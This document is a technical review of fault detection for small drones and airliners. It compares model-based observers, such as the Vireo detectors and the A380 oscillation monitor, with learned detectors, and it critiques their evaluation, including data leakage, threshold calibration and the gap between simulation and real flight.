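The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. The condition therefore means that every independent disturbance must have its own direct effect on how fast the measurements change. The observer must also be able to reduce the remaining estimation errors to zero over time. A useful residual requires more independent measurements than disturbances, because otherwise no information is left to check for faults once the disturbances are removed.

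On the Vireo, a sideways gust acts directly on the roll and yaw rates, and gyroscopes measure both, so the gust meets the rank condition. If the aircraft measured only its roll angle, the condition would fail, because a gust changes that angle only through the roll rate. Even with both gyroscopes, removing the gust also weakens the signal from an aileron error, because both act mainly on roll. The combination of roll and yaw rates that cancels the gust keeps only about an eighth of the aileron error's immediate effect. A fault that acts in exactly the same direction as a removed disturbance cannot be detected.

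An H-infinity filter limits the effect of disturbances instead of removing it. The designer looks for the filter with the smallest worst-case gain *g*, such that

size of the estimation error ≤ *g* × size of the disturbance

for every disturbance the design allows. Size here means the square root of the signal's total energy over time. The engineer supplies typical disturbance sizes and limits on the model's error, and does not need a probability distribution. In return, the filter comes with a worst-case guarantee, though not with a false-alarm rate.

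A residual must respond to faults as well as resist disturbances, because a residual that is always zero would be unaffected by disturbances but would never reveal a fault. The Vireo detector with one residual per elevon avoids this problem by estimating the elevon angles. One filter estimates the aileron angle from the roll motion, and another estimates the elevator angle, which is half the sum of the elevon angles, from the pitch rate. The detector then converts these into estimates of the left and right elevon angles.

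Venkataraman and colleagues designed the filters for airspeeds from 12 to 20 metres per second. For the roll model, they assumed an error of 1% in slow motions, rising to 100% in very fast ones. They calculated the worst-case gain from aileron movement to the error in estimating it. The upper bound on this gain was about 1.2 for this design, 1.6 for one that allowed for changes in airspeed but not for model error, and 2.1 for designs based on a single airspeed. In flight, all four designs detected nearly every fault at about the same time, so this design's lower bound did not make detection noticeably faster.

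### One model for each fault

Venkataraman and Seiler, in *Model-Based Detection and Isolation of Rudder Faults for a Small UAS*, consider an aircraft with a split rudder, whose controller can use the healthy half only if the detector identifies which half is stuck. A detector can identify the faulty component by giving each component its own residual, as the Vireo detector above does, or by running a bank of filters, each with a model of the vehicle in a different condition.

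The Vireo's three-model detector is a bank of Kalman filters. To estimate where the surface has jammed, the two fault models ignore commands to the stuck elevon and treat its angle as an extra state that hardly changes. In the standard method, the probability *P*ᵢ of each model changes with every sample according to

*P*ᵢ(*k*+1) = *ℓ*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*k*) / Σⱼ *ℓ*ⱼ*P*ⱼ(*k*)

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the likelihood of the latest innovation if model *i* is correct. Models that predict the measurements well gain probability at the expense of the others.

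Venkataraman and colleagues replaced the likelihood with e^(−0.04*R*), where *R* is the squared error in roll rate plus 36 times the squared error in roll angle. The probabilities change only when *R* exceeds 0.08 in at least two of the three filters. If the angles are in radians, as in the paper's aircraft models, this threshold corresponds to an error of about 16° per second in roll rate alone or 2.7° in roll angle alone. The detector selects whichever model has a probability above 50%.

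These settings make the detector slow. The healthy model starts with a probability of 98% and each fault model with 1%. Before a fault model can become more probable than the healthy one, the differences between their *R* values over successive samples must add up to about 115 (the natural logarithm of 98, divided by 0.04). A factor larger than 0.04 would speed up detection but make the probabilities more sensitive to brief errors.

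A bank of filters needs a list of faults and a model of each, so the number of filters grows with the list. A single filter can also represent a fault as an extra state. Janakiraman and colleagues run two filters on simulated data from a Cessna Citation jet, one with an extra state for the airspeed fault and one without. A shift in probability towards the filter with the extra state indicates a fault, and that filter also supplies a corrected airspeed. As evidence that such a check is needed, they cite an Airbus article in which 44 of 55 reported cases of unreliable airspeed at take-off came from an obstructed probe.

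### Three detectors on one aircraft

Three of these designs were tested on the same recordings from the Vireo flights. Running the detectors after the flights should give the same detection delays as running them on board, because a detector has no effect on the aircraft until it declares a fault.

| | Roll-rate residual | One residual per elevon | Three models side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the model | 6 | 32 | 43 |
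| Bandwidth of smoothing filter | 2 rad/s | 10 rad/s | 5 rad/s |
| Final threshold | 12.5° per second | 5° of elevon angle | 50% model probability |
| Average delay for the ten faults all three declared | 5.4 s | 4.3 s | 7.7 s |

The number of states in a detector is a rough guide to its computing time. The roll-rate detector has four states for the aircraft and two for the servo. The three-model detector has 43, most of which represent the 0.05-second delay in the control system. Halving the sampling rate would reduce the total to 31.

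Venkataraman set the thresholds of the first two detectors using two fault-free flights with large manoeuvres. As the aircraft rolled into a 35° banked turn, the measured roll rate peaked at about 97° per second, while the model predicted about 83° per second. The smoothed residual reached 12° per second, and the threshold is slightly higher, at 12.5° per second. In the same turn, the left elevon residual peaked at 3.7°. In the other flight, a command to climb 15 metres shifted both elevon residuals because the pitch model leaves out the phugoid. The 5° threshold for the elevon residuals exceeds both errors.

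The detector with one residual per elevon was the fastest on all ten faults, beating the roll-rate detector by 0.3 to 4.6 seconds, with a median lead of 0.8 seconds. Differences in smoothing may account for much of that lead. If the bandwidths in the table are half-power frequencies, the filter on the roll-rate residual delays slow signals by about 1.2 seconds and the filter on the elevon residuals by about 0.24 seconds. The three-model detector was 1.4 to 6.4 seconds slower than the elevon detector, and Venkataraman and colleagues suggest that detecting every fault may require this extra time.

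However, the evidence that the three-model detector misses fewer faults is weak. The other two detectors missed only one fault, the third of the first flight, and Venkataraman's thesis excludes that fault because of problems with how the test was run. The later paper includes it and reports that the three-model detector took 7.8 seconds to detect it. One passage in the paper states that the other two detectors missed nothing, but its table and conclusions show the missed fault.

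The aircraft's manoeuvre affected the detection delay more than the choice of detector did. The roll-rate detector declared one 5° fault after 2.5 seconds in a turn and another after 12.9 seconds in straight flight. For the same two faults, the detector with one residual per elevon took 1.9 and 8.3 seconds, and the three-model detector took 4.0 and 14.7 seconds. In the second flight, the roll-rate detector also detected faults faster at steeper bank angles, taking 5.2 to 8.8 seconds at up to 10° and 2.2 to 2.8 seconds at 10° to 30°, although the faults in the steeper turns were also 1° to 2° larger.

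The fault angles explain the long delays in straight flight. The test angles of 5° to 7° are relative to the elevon's neutral position, but in steady level flight the Vireo already holds its elevons about 6° up. According to Venkataraman, all the test faults were within 1° of this trim position, so in straight flight the elevon had jammed close to where the autopilot wanted it. (The range of 7° up to 5° down in which the aircraft can still hold level flight is also relative to trim.)

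The 9-second limit covers faults within 1° of trim, so it applies to these tests, but it comes from the worst simulated manoeuvre, a steady 20° turn to the left. In simulated level flight, the Vireo stayed within all its limits for the full 100 seconds when the elevon jammed between 3° above and 2° below trim. A delay of 12.9 seconds in straight flight therefore exceeds the 9-second limit but may not have endangered the aircraft.

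Without a fault, the residuals are largest in turns, which is also where faults are easiest to detect. A lower threshold in straight flight could therefore shorten the longest delays without adding many false alarms. Venkataraman suggests varying the thresholds with time or with the aircraft's state, but the flight comparison used fixed thresholds.

### The Airbus A380's oscillation monitor

The Airbus A380's certified monitor for oscillating control surfaces runs in the flight control computer and covers the ailerons, elevators and rudders. It compares the measured position of a surface with a position calculated from the command and a model of the hydraulic actuator. It doesn't need a model of how the aircraft flies, because the command and the measured position both come from the actuator's control loop.

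The model calculates the speed of the actuator's rod as

*V* = *V*₀ √[Δ*P* / (Δ*P*ref + *kV*₀²/*S*)]

Here *V*₀ is the speed the command would produce without any load, Δ*P* the hydraulic pressure, Δ*P*ref a reference pressure and *S* the area of the piston. The constant *k* represents the resistance of a second actuator, which the working one drags along. The in-service version leaves out aerodynamic forces and uses constant values for the pressure and resistance. This reduces computation and means the monitor does not depend on further sensors.

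The monitor divides the residual into frequency bands and counts how often it alternately crosses a positive and a negative threshold. Model error during a large manoeuvre may cause one or two crossings, while an oscillation keeps causing them. The count falls again after a while, so isolated crossings do not add up to a false alarm. Airbus tested the method for several hundred flight hours on four A380s before it entered service.

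Detecting smaller oscillations requires a better model. On one recorded A380 flight, the residual reached about 1° during large manoeuvres and regularly exceeded 0.2° at quieter times, so a threshold of 0.25° caused false alarms. *A model-based technique for early and robust detection of oscillatory failure case* describes how Airbus and Bordeaux University used a nonlinear filter to estimate the aerodynamic load and the actuator's resistance during flight. This reduced the residual's peak to about 0.6° and eliminated the false alarms at 0.25°. The new method detected a simulated oscillation of 0.4° in 0.70 seconds, against 0.72 seconds for the in-service method. However, the filter absorbed part of the oscillation, so with the 0.25° threshold the method could not detect anything smaller than 0.4°.

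Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2023) report in *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* that a certified version of nonlinear filtering later entered service on the A350. Other types of actuator need different models. *Oscillatory failure detection in Flight Control System of civil aircraft* uses a linear model with a feedback filter for electro-hydrostatic actuators, which have their own electric pump.

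The European Union's ADDSAFE project tested whether advanced model-based methods could work on airliners, using a shared benchmark simulation of a commercial aircraft. *Actuator fault detection in aircraft systems* presents one of the project's results, an oscillation monitor that reconstructs the fault from a differentiator's estimates of how fast a noisy signal is changing. Keijzer and colleagues note that differentiator methods have since worked on real flight data, but the A350 solution they describe uses nonlinear filtering.

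### Newer observers

Recent work on observers has concentrated on guarantees. The method of Keijzer and colleagues starts from limits on the uncertain quantities in an actuator model, such as a hydraulic pressure between 15 and 29 newtons per square millimetre. The detector uses these limits to continuously calculate lower and upper bounds on its estimation error. In a healthy actuator the lower bound can never exceed the upper one, so the detector declares a fault when it does.

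This rules out false alarms as long as the assumed limits are correct, and the paper also derives conditions that guarantee detection. Each check takes only 120 arithmetic operations. The method won a fault-detection competition at the 2020 world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control. Keijzer and colleagues tested it in many simulations and on two hours of fault-free flight data from Airbus. Two hours without a false alarm would show only that the rate is below about 1.5 an hour, so confidence in a much lower rate depends on the proof and its assumed limits.

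Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, extends a proportional-integral observer for a quadcopter to faults that change over time. The observer estimates the fault along with the state:

*f̂*(*k*+1) = *f̂*(*k*) + *L*ᵢ[*y*(*k*) − *Cx̂*(*k*)]

The fault estimate keeps changing until the residual reaches zero. Many earlier designs assume a constant fault. Wafi proves that if the fault changes by at most *Δ* per sample and the disturbance is never larger than *D*, the estimation error eventually stays below

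*M*(*D* + *Δ*) / (1 − *ρ*)

The constants *M* ≥ 1 and *ρ* < 1 describe how the observer's errors decay. If *ρ* is 0.75, the bound is at least four times *D* + *Δ*. An estimated fault smaller than the bound could be due entirely to a disturbance.

The proof also requires a rank condition, which the engineer must check for each set of faults. The paper's hover model meets it for actuator faults but not for constant sensor errors. In that model, a pitch reading that is 3° too high produces the same measurements as a drone that is pitched by 3°. A real tilt would make the drone accelerate horizontally, but the model leaves out horizontal motion. The guarantee therefore does not cover the paper's simulations with constant sensor faults. All of Wafi's results come from simulation, and Wafi plans to run tests on a real drone.

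## Training a detector on recorded data

Much of the work of building a data-driven detector is preparing the recordings. The engineer collects flight recordings, labels the faults in them, cuts them into short windows and trains a model on some of the windows. The engineer then sets the threshold using healthy flights that were not used in training, and tests the detector on a further set of flights. Dividing up the flights incorrectly can raise the measured accuracy more than a better model would.

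### Collecting and labelling flights

The faults in a recording may be natural, injected or simulated. Natural faults happen in ordinary flying. Engineers inject a fault by damaging a part or by having the autopilot's software imitate the damage during a real flight. Simulated faults occur only in a computer model of the aircraft.

Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) recorded the *ALFA* dataset by injecting faults into a model aircraft with a 2-metre wingspan. They changed its autopilot software so that a command from the ground could cut the engine or hold a control surface in one position, while a safety pilot stood ready to restore normal control. The software logged the start of each fault to within about 0.2 seconds, so researchers can use the recordings to measure detection delay. Because the pilot had to be able to save the aircraft, the dataset excludes faults such as an elevator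 stuck fully down. It contains 66 minutes of normal flight and 13 minutes of flight with a fault.

*RflyMAD* (Le, Jin and colleagues, 2023) combines simulated and real quadcopter flights. Half of the simulations run the autopilot software on an ordinary computer, and the other half run it on real autopilot hardware connected to the simulator. In the real flights, modified autopilot software weakened the signal to a motor or added errors to a sensor reading. The real flights include no propeller faults, and a motor with a weakened signal loses thrust but probably does not vibrate like one with a chipped propeller. The simulations include propeller faults, as well as 300 cases of wind, which is listed as a type of fault although it is a disturbance.

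Kabaoglu and Sariel's UAV-SEAD dataset contains 52 hours of real flight, and all its anomalies occurred naturally. Experts marked about two and a half hours as anomalous. Errors in the drone's position make up three quarters of that time, and poor light for a camera can cause them even when no part is broken. Mechanical and electrical anomalies, the category closest to component faults, cover 47 flights and less than 13 minutes. The labels mark anomalous regions without exact start times, so they are of little use for measuring detection delay.

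| Dataset | Real flights | What the real flights contain | Simulated flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFA | 47 sequences | 23 injected engine failures, 14 injected control-surface faults, 10 healthy sequences | None |
| RflyMAD | 497 | 231 injected motor faults, 182 injected sensor faults, 84 healthy flights | 5,132, of which 400 healthy |
| UAV-SEAD | 1,396 | 355 flights with natural anomalies in a known category, 141 with unclassified ones, 900 healthy flights | None |

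The summary of the ALFA paper gives 24 control-surface scenarios, but its own table shows that ten of these are sequences without a fault.

### Cutting recordings into windows

Most models take an input of fixed size, so engineers cut each recording into windows of equal length, which usually overlap. *AeroTSBoost* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut UAV-SEAD into windows of 96 samples at 10 samples a second and started a new window every 8 samples. This gave 218,537 windows, of which 7.2% were anomalous.

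A long window holds more evidence but can slow detection. For the first few seconds after a fault, most of a 9.6-second window still contains data from before the fault, and in the worst case a fault on the Vireo must be detected within 9 seconds.

Preparing the data can also introduce information that an onboard detector would not have. Wei and colleagues filled gaps in the recordings by interpolating between earlier and later measurements. During a flight, the later measurement is not yet available, and they note that an onboard version would need another method. However, they scaled each channel using statistics from the training windows alone, which keeps the test data from influencing the model.

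### A classifier trained on labelled faults

A classifier takes a window and gives a probability for each condition on a list, such as "healthy" and "damaged propeller". Torre, Pose and Giribet (2025), in *Propeller Damage Detection*, built a simple one. A chipped propeller makes the drone vibrate at the speed of its rotation, so they measured the strength of vibration in 22 frequency bands, each 5 Hz wide, for three accelerometers and three gyroscopes. The resulting 132 numbers go into a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Its last step, the softmax function, converts one raw output *z*ⱼ per class into probabilities that add up to 1:

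*q*ⱼ = e^(*z*ⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(*z*ᵢ)

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy:

*L* = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln *q*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11 and 1% gives a loss of 4.6, so training penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

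Decision trees can also serve as the classifier, in place of a neural network. Wei and colleagues reduced each of 87 channels to 18 statistics, such as its average, spread and change from the start of the window to the end. They then trained a sequence of decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They gave anomalous windows extra weight in the loss because such windows were rare.

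A classifier trained on data with labels for each component can isolate a fault as well as detect it. It needs recordings of every fault it is meant to recognize, and it has no class for any other fault. With few recordings, it tends to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training flights that other flights do not share. In *Real-time Fault Detection on Small Fixed-Wing UAVs using Machine Learning*, Bronz, Baskaya and colleagues (2020) reached up to 95% accuracy in real flights with a classifier based on eleven flight logs, but acknowledged that limited data had caused overfitting.

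### An autoencoder or one-class model trained on healthy flights

An autoencoder can learn from healthy flights alone. Its first half compresses a window *x* into a few numbers, and its second half tries to rebuild the window from them. The loss is the average squared difference between the *n* values in the original and those in the rebuilt window *x̂*:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

Because of the compression, the network cannot copy the window exactly and has to rely on patterns that recur in healthy flight, such as the way roll follows the aileron command. It should reconstruct a window that breaks those patterns poorly. After training, the same squared difference serves as the anomaly score. The score does not identify the fault, although the channels with the largest errors may give a clue.

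One-class models also learn from healthy data, but they don't reconstruct their input. They learn the region that healthy windows occupy and give a high score to any window outside it. Freeman's detector for roll manoeuvres is a simple example.

Wei and colleagues tested their decision trees and an autoencoder on UAV-SEAD flights that neither had trained on. The decision trees scored 0.64 and the autoencoder 0.22 on the area under the precision-recall curve. This area summarises precision (the fraction of alarms that are true) and recall (the fraction of anomalous windows detected) over all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the fraction of windows that are anomalous.

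The comparison favours the trees, because they had trained on labelled examples of the same four categories of anomaly. It also shows a real weakness of autoencoders, since some faults produce windows that are easy to rebuild. Autoencoders also perform worse when trained on small datasets. In tests on 18 flights of a hexacopter (a drone with six rotors), some with chipped blades, the autoencoder ranked last among the methods, which *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) attributes to overfitting on about 800 training windows.

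### A learned predictor whose error is the residual

A learned predictor does the job that the roll equation does in a model-based detector. The simplest kind, an autoregressive model, predicts the next measurement as a weighted sum of the last *n*:

*ŷ*(*t*) = *b*₁*y*(*t*−1) + *b*₂*y*(*t*−2) + … + *b*ₙ*y*(*t*−*n*)

Training chooses the weights *b* that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors, Σ[*y*(*t*) − *ŷ*(*t*)]². If the training flights were fault-free, the error *y*(*t*) − *ŷ*(*t*) can serve directly as a residual. A neural network can replace the weighted sum. The predictor can also take the autopilot's commands as inputs, which should help when the controller's corrections mask a fault.

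Huang, Zhu and Kopsaftopoulos (2026), in *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis*, extended this design to estimate the size of the damage. They clipped 2 to 10 mm from the propeller tips of a hexacopter and recorded 18 outdoor flights of about 250 seconds each. In their models, the weights vary smoothly with the length *k* missing from the tip. Given a new recording, the detector searches for the value *k̂* that makes the prediction errors smallest, and divides it by its standard error:

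*t* = *k̂* / *σ̂*ₖ

The detector declares damage if *t* is further from zero than a set threshold. The threshold is chosen so that a healthy propeller would exceed it with a small probability, such as 5%. Each of three motors has its own model, so the detector runs three tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 15%. Dividing the chosen probability by three for each test keeps the overall chance to at most 5%.

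The calculation assumes that the prediction errors are Gaussian and independent. Huang and colleagues also flew each combination of motor and damage only once, so a difference in wind between two flights could be mistaken for a difference in damage.

### Setting the threshold on healthy flights

Classifier probabilities and autoencoder errors rarely follow a distribution that the engineer can write down, so the engineer has to set the threshold from data. Some healthy flights are kept out of training for this calibration. The model fits its training flights better than it will fit new ones, so a threshold based on the training flights would be too low.

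Conformal calibration turns the held-back scores into a guarantee. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest. To keep the probability of a false alarm at or below *α*, set the threshold at the score whose rank is

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and an *α* of 1%, this is the highest of the 99. The reasoning is short: if a new healthy score is equally likely to take any place among the 100, it has a 1% chance of being the highest. With fewer than 99 scores, no threshold can guarantee 1%. The guarantee needs neither Gaussian noise nor a good model. A poor model simply gets a high threshold and misses more faults.

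The guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new scores is equally probable. Scores from consecutive windows of a flight are not exchangeable, because the windows share samples, a gust raises several scores in a row, and the battery voltage falls during the flight. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) raises the same issue for cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on one part of the data and test on another. It warns that the result can be very uncertain when there are few independent recordings, however many samples each contains.

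A more defensible method uses only the highest score from each flight. Whole flights come closer to being exchangeable, at least if their length and conditions resemble those of future flights, but using one score per flight makes *n* much smaller. If an engineer held back all 900 healthy flights in UAV-SEAD, which average 2.6 minutes, the lowest false-alarm rate the method could guarantee would be one flight in 901, or about one in 38 hours of flying. That is far more frequent than one per 1,000 hours, and holding back every healthy flight would leave none for training.

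The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 calibration flights and a target of 1%, there is a 5% chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 3%. Some variants for time series adjust the threshold based on recent errors, but this requires knowing which alarms were false, and that information isn't available during a flight.

Researchers often pick the threshold that gives the best result on the test data. Wei and colleagues did this for some of their figures, which they described as upper bounds. An operator has to set the threshold before the flight, so they can expect worse results.

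### How windows from one flight inflate accuracy

Suppose windows of 100 samples start one sample apart, and a researcher randomly assigns 80% of them to training and the rest to testing. Then 96% of the test windows share 99 of their 100 samples with at least one training window. A model could therefore pass this test by memorising the training windows, without learning anything about faults.

*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) compares this kind of split with two others. One assigns single samples at random, which is even worse because it also scrambles their order in time. The other, which the paper adopts, cuts each recording into separate chunks, assigns whole chunks to training or testing, and only then forms windows inside each chunk, so no sample can appear in both sets.

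Windows of data from the same flight share a drone, a battery, the day's weather and the way the propellers were fitted. If they also share a label and are split between the training and test sets, the model can score well by recognising the flight rather than the fault. Assigning each flight entirely to one set prevents this.

Test scores can be greatly inflated when segments of the same recording appear in both the training and test sets. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) measured this effect in a related task, identifying drones from their radio signals. The classifier scored 0.739 on a scale from 0 to 1 when segments of one recording could appear in both sets, but 0.527 when each recording was kept in a single set.

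Wei and colleagues tested their fault detector on three splits of the UAV-SEAD dataset. Training on the early part of every flight and testing on the last part gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.75. Removing the windows near the boundaries, so that no training and test windows overlapped, reduced the area to 0.61, and testing on new flights gave 0.64. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the three test sets contain different windows. Removing the boundary windows alone cut the number of anomalous test windows from 3,602 to 1,248. For comparison, replacing an ordinary random forest with their method raised the area by 0.06 on the easiest split.

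The area under the ROC curve, a more common measure, stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 in all three tests. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous window scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. When anomalies are rare, it can stay high even though many alarms are false.

Torre and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on flights from a different day, with different wind. Their classifier labelled all 456 test windows correctly, but the windows came from two flights of about two minutes each, one healthy and one with a chipped propeller. If the damaged flight counts as one independent fault, it shows only that the probability of missing such a fault is below 95%.

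Files held out for testing can come from the same flights as the training files. Keipour and colleagues cut the ALFA sequences from longer recordings, some of which contain several faults. Wei and colleagues held out whole ALFA sequences and reached an area under the curve of 0.93, but their training and test sets may still have contained parts of the same flight.

### Sarker and colleagues' hexacopter

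*A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest accuracies from real flights. Its detector estimates how much of the blade is missing from each of a hexacopter's six rotors. The input is a table of 18 measurements taken at 100 moments: position, velocity, attitude angles and rotation rates, each along three axes, and the speeds of the six rotors. Three convolutional layers detect short patterns in the table and feed a layer of 256 units, which feeds six outputs, one per rotor.

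The training loss is the mean squared difference between the estimated and true breakage. Elsewhere the paper describes a softmax output and a cross-entropy loss, which is hard to reconcile with this task. Softmax outputs always add up to 1, so they could not all be 0 when none of the six rotors is broken.

Sarker and colleagues first tried the network in simulation. They generated 200 scenarios of 30 seconds, each with a random combination of breakages of up to 10% of the blade radius. Sliding a one-second window forward by 0.01 seconds at a time produced 2,901 windows per scenario, or 580,200 in all, but these represent only 200 independent combinations of damage. The researchers used 464,160 windows for training and 116,040 for testing, and most of the test errors were below one percentage point. They do not say whether they split the data by window or by scenario. The counts fit both,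 since they equal 160 and 40 complete scenarios.

For the flight tests, the researchers cut 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% from the blade tips of one rotor at a time, which gave 24 fault cases. The hexacopter hovered or flew a full route in calm wind. They retrained the network from scratch on these recordings, so the flight results do not show whether training in simulation carries over to a real aircraft. The flight data had 10 samples a second, so each window covered 10 seconds instead of one.

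| Test on flight recordings | Result |
|---|---|
| Breakage of a single rotor correct to within 1 percentage point | 99.15% to 99.51%, depending on the rotor |
| Breakage of all six rotors correct to within 1 percentage point | 96.39% |
| Damaged rotor mistaken for a particular other rotor | About 0.1% at most |

The single-rotor figures make the detector look more accurate than it is. Only one rotor was damaged at a time, so if the fault cases contributed equally, each rotor was intact in at least five windows out of six. A detector that always reported 0% breakage would therefore score about 83% or more on this measure. The result for all six rotors is more informative, because such a detector would be wrong in every window with a fault.

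The data split is a more serious concern. Sarker and colleagues divided the flight data at random, with 80% of the samples for training and 20% for testing, and made sure that both sets covered all the rotors and levels of damage. They do not mention grouping the samples by flight. As described, the procedure would put windows from the same flight in both sets, including overlapping windows if the sliding step was shorter than the window. The inputs include the drone's position, which could help the network recognise a particular flight and hence its damage. The results therefore show that the network can interpolate within flights partly included in its training data. Its performance on a new flight is unknown and could be close to 96% or far below it.

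Sarker and colleagues call for tests on unseen faults, such as 30% breakage, and under a wider range of flight conditions. They do not report a detection delay.

### From simulation to real flight

Simulation can supply faults that would be too dangerous to fly, but a classifier trained on it may fail on a real drone. Tong, Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost between the two in *Machine Learning for UAV Propeller Fault Detection* (2023). They ran normal, bent and cracked propellers on a test bench and trained a network to predict the thrust and torque of each kind from its speed. They then used these propeller models in a simulated quadcopter to generate flights for all 16 combinations of healthy and faulty propellers. The classifier took 5 seconds of motor speeds, attitude angles and rotation rates as input.

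| Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Held-out windows from the simulated training flights | 99.97% |
| Simulated flights through different waypoints | 85.66% |
| Simulated flights with 30% more weight | 80.02% |
| Real indoor flights | 76.32% |

The gap between simulation and reality explains only part of the drop from above 99% to 76.3%. Neighbouring windows in the first test shared 99 of 100 samples, and a new route in the simulator cut the accuracy by 14 percentage points. Weight may explain part of the rest, since Tong and colleagues list the real drone at 2.025 kg and the simulated one used for training at 1.5 kg. A heavier drone and one with four damaged propellers both need faster rotors, which is why the classifier confused the two in simulation.

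The figure for real flight reflects a correction to the simulator. Without it, accuracy on the real drone was below 50%. The simulated drone was perfectly balanced and hovered with all four motors at nearly the same speed, but the real one had an off-centre weight and needed different motor speeds. Tong and colleagues measured these differences in hover and weakened the simulated propellers to match. The real flights covered only five of the 16 conditions because the drone never had more than one damaged propeller.

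Members of the same group then raised the accuracy in real flight to 96%. In *Simulation-to-reality UAV Fault Diagnosis with Deep Learning*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) kept the balance correction but replaced the inputs with the drone's angular accelerations and the squares of its rotor speeds. A propeller's thrust is proportional to the square of its speed, so these quantities have a nearly linear relation in a healthy drone on any route, and a damaged propeller changes that relation.

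They also added a second term to the loss:

*L* = *L*(cross-entropy) + *λL*(MMD)

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart the network's internal representations of simulated and real healthy flights are on average, and *λ* sets its weight. Reducing MMD pushes the network to treat the two alike. Training requires no real flights with a broken propeller, but the method assumes that reality differs from simulation in much the same way for faulty flights as for healthy ones. For the tests, a pilot flew indoors for about two minutes in each of five conditions. *DDCNN* (2023) also trains on simulated faults and healthy real flights, and *Simulation-to-reality UAV Fault Diagnosis in windy environments* (2023) applies this approach to outdoor flight.

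Data from healthy flights can also help transfer a classifier between real aircraft. Torre and colleagues trained on one quadcopter and tested on a larger one whose rotors turned more slowly. Rescaling the vibration frequencies to match raised the accuracy from 95.2% to 99.1%. On a hexacopter, the method failed, giving every window the same label whether or not a propeller was damaged.

Adding a few real faults to the training data seems to help even more. Le and colleagues trained a network to detect a weakened motor during hover. Trained only on simulated data, it classified real flight data correctly 63% of the time with one type of simulation and 55.9% with the other. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Adding 40 real samples to the 400 simulated ones raised both figures to about 96%.

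However, they drew the real training and test samples from one pool of 600, and the whole dataset has only 497 real flights, so some samples must share a flight. If the 40 added samples came from the test flights, part of the improvement comes from leakage.

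## Tests of both kinds on the same vehicle

The test results for the Vireo's detectors and for Sarker and colleagues' hexacopter network cannot show which works better, because the aircraft, the faults and the scoring all differ. A ranking needs both kinds of detector, model-based and data-driven, running on the same recordings, but most studies compare detectors only with others of the same kind, as Mersha, Dai and Hirota point out in *Physics-based fault detection for aircraft angle of attack sensors* (2026). Even on shared recordings, one detector can have an advantage because it receives more signals, is tuned more carefully or has a lower threshold.

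### Aileron faults on a small aircraft

Freeman made an early comparison in real flight, which he published in 2013 with Pandita, Srivastava and Balas and then included in his thesis. In each test, the autopilot of an Ultra Stick 25e held the wings level for two seconds, then rolled the aircraft 20° to one side and 20° to the other. Eight seconds into the test, a fault began to offset the aileron from its commanded angle, and two more pairs of rolls followed. The fault was either a bias, which appeared at once, or a ramp, which grew until the 20-second mark. Freeman flew the 10° bias three times and every other fault four times.

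The model-based detector was an H-infinity filter that estimated the aileron's offset. The data-driven detector was the anomaly score that compares the frequencies in the roll-angle error with those of healthy flights. Freeman measured the two in different ways:

| Fault | Error of the model-based estimate (0 is best, 1 is worst) | Time for the anomaly score to cross its threshold | Time the score stayed above it |
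|---|---|---|---|
| 5° ramp | 0.185 | 2.52 s | 0.12 s |
| 10° ramp | 0.134 | 0.22 s | 1.22 s |
| 5° bias | 0.159 | 0.16 s | 5.64 s |
| 10° bias | 0.093 | 0.30 s | 6.50 s |

The error measure is the Theil inequality coefficient:

TIC = RMS(*f̂* − *f*) / [RMS(*f̂*) + RMS(*f*)]

Here *f* is the true offset, *f̂* is the estimate, and RMS is the root mean square over the flight. An estimate that was always 31% below the true offset would give a coefficient of 0.185, and one that was always 17% below would give 0.093. The coefficient also rises if the estimate is noisy or late, so a high value can come from either a slow detector or an inaccurate one.

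These figures cannot show which detector was faster, because Freeman set a threshold for the anomaly score but not for the filter's estimate, so the filter has no detection time to compare. He describes the estimate as following the ramps within a couple of seconds, about as long as the anomaly score took on the 5° ramp.

Some of the scores may have crossed the threshold by chance. The ramps took 12 seconds to reach full size, so after 0.22 seconds the 10° ramp had moved the aileron by only about 0.2°. That is probably too little to change the roll angle noticeably that quickly, so ordinary variation between flights is a likelier cause. The 5° ramp had reached about 1° when the score crossed its threshold, but the score stayed high for only 0.12 seconds, or six samples. A detector that waited for half a second of high scores, to avoid false alarms, would probably have missed this fault. Each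 row of the table comes from a single flight, although Freeman made 15 flights with faults.

The two detectors also had unequal information. The filter received four signals (aileron command, roll rate, yaw rate and roll angle), while the anomaly score used only the roll-angle error. However, the anomaly score benefited from the fixed script. It works only while the aircraft repeats the manoeuvres of the healthy flights, which the filter does not require.

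Freeman shows four healthy flights. If the anomaly score was trained on only those four, its estimate of normal variation was imprecise. With four Gaussian values, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate, so a threshold meant to lie at three standard deviations could be far from that level. Neither detector raised an alarm in the healthy flight that Freeman plotted, but about 20 seconds of flight is far too little to estimate false alarms per hour.

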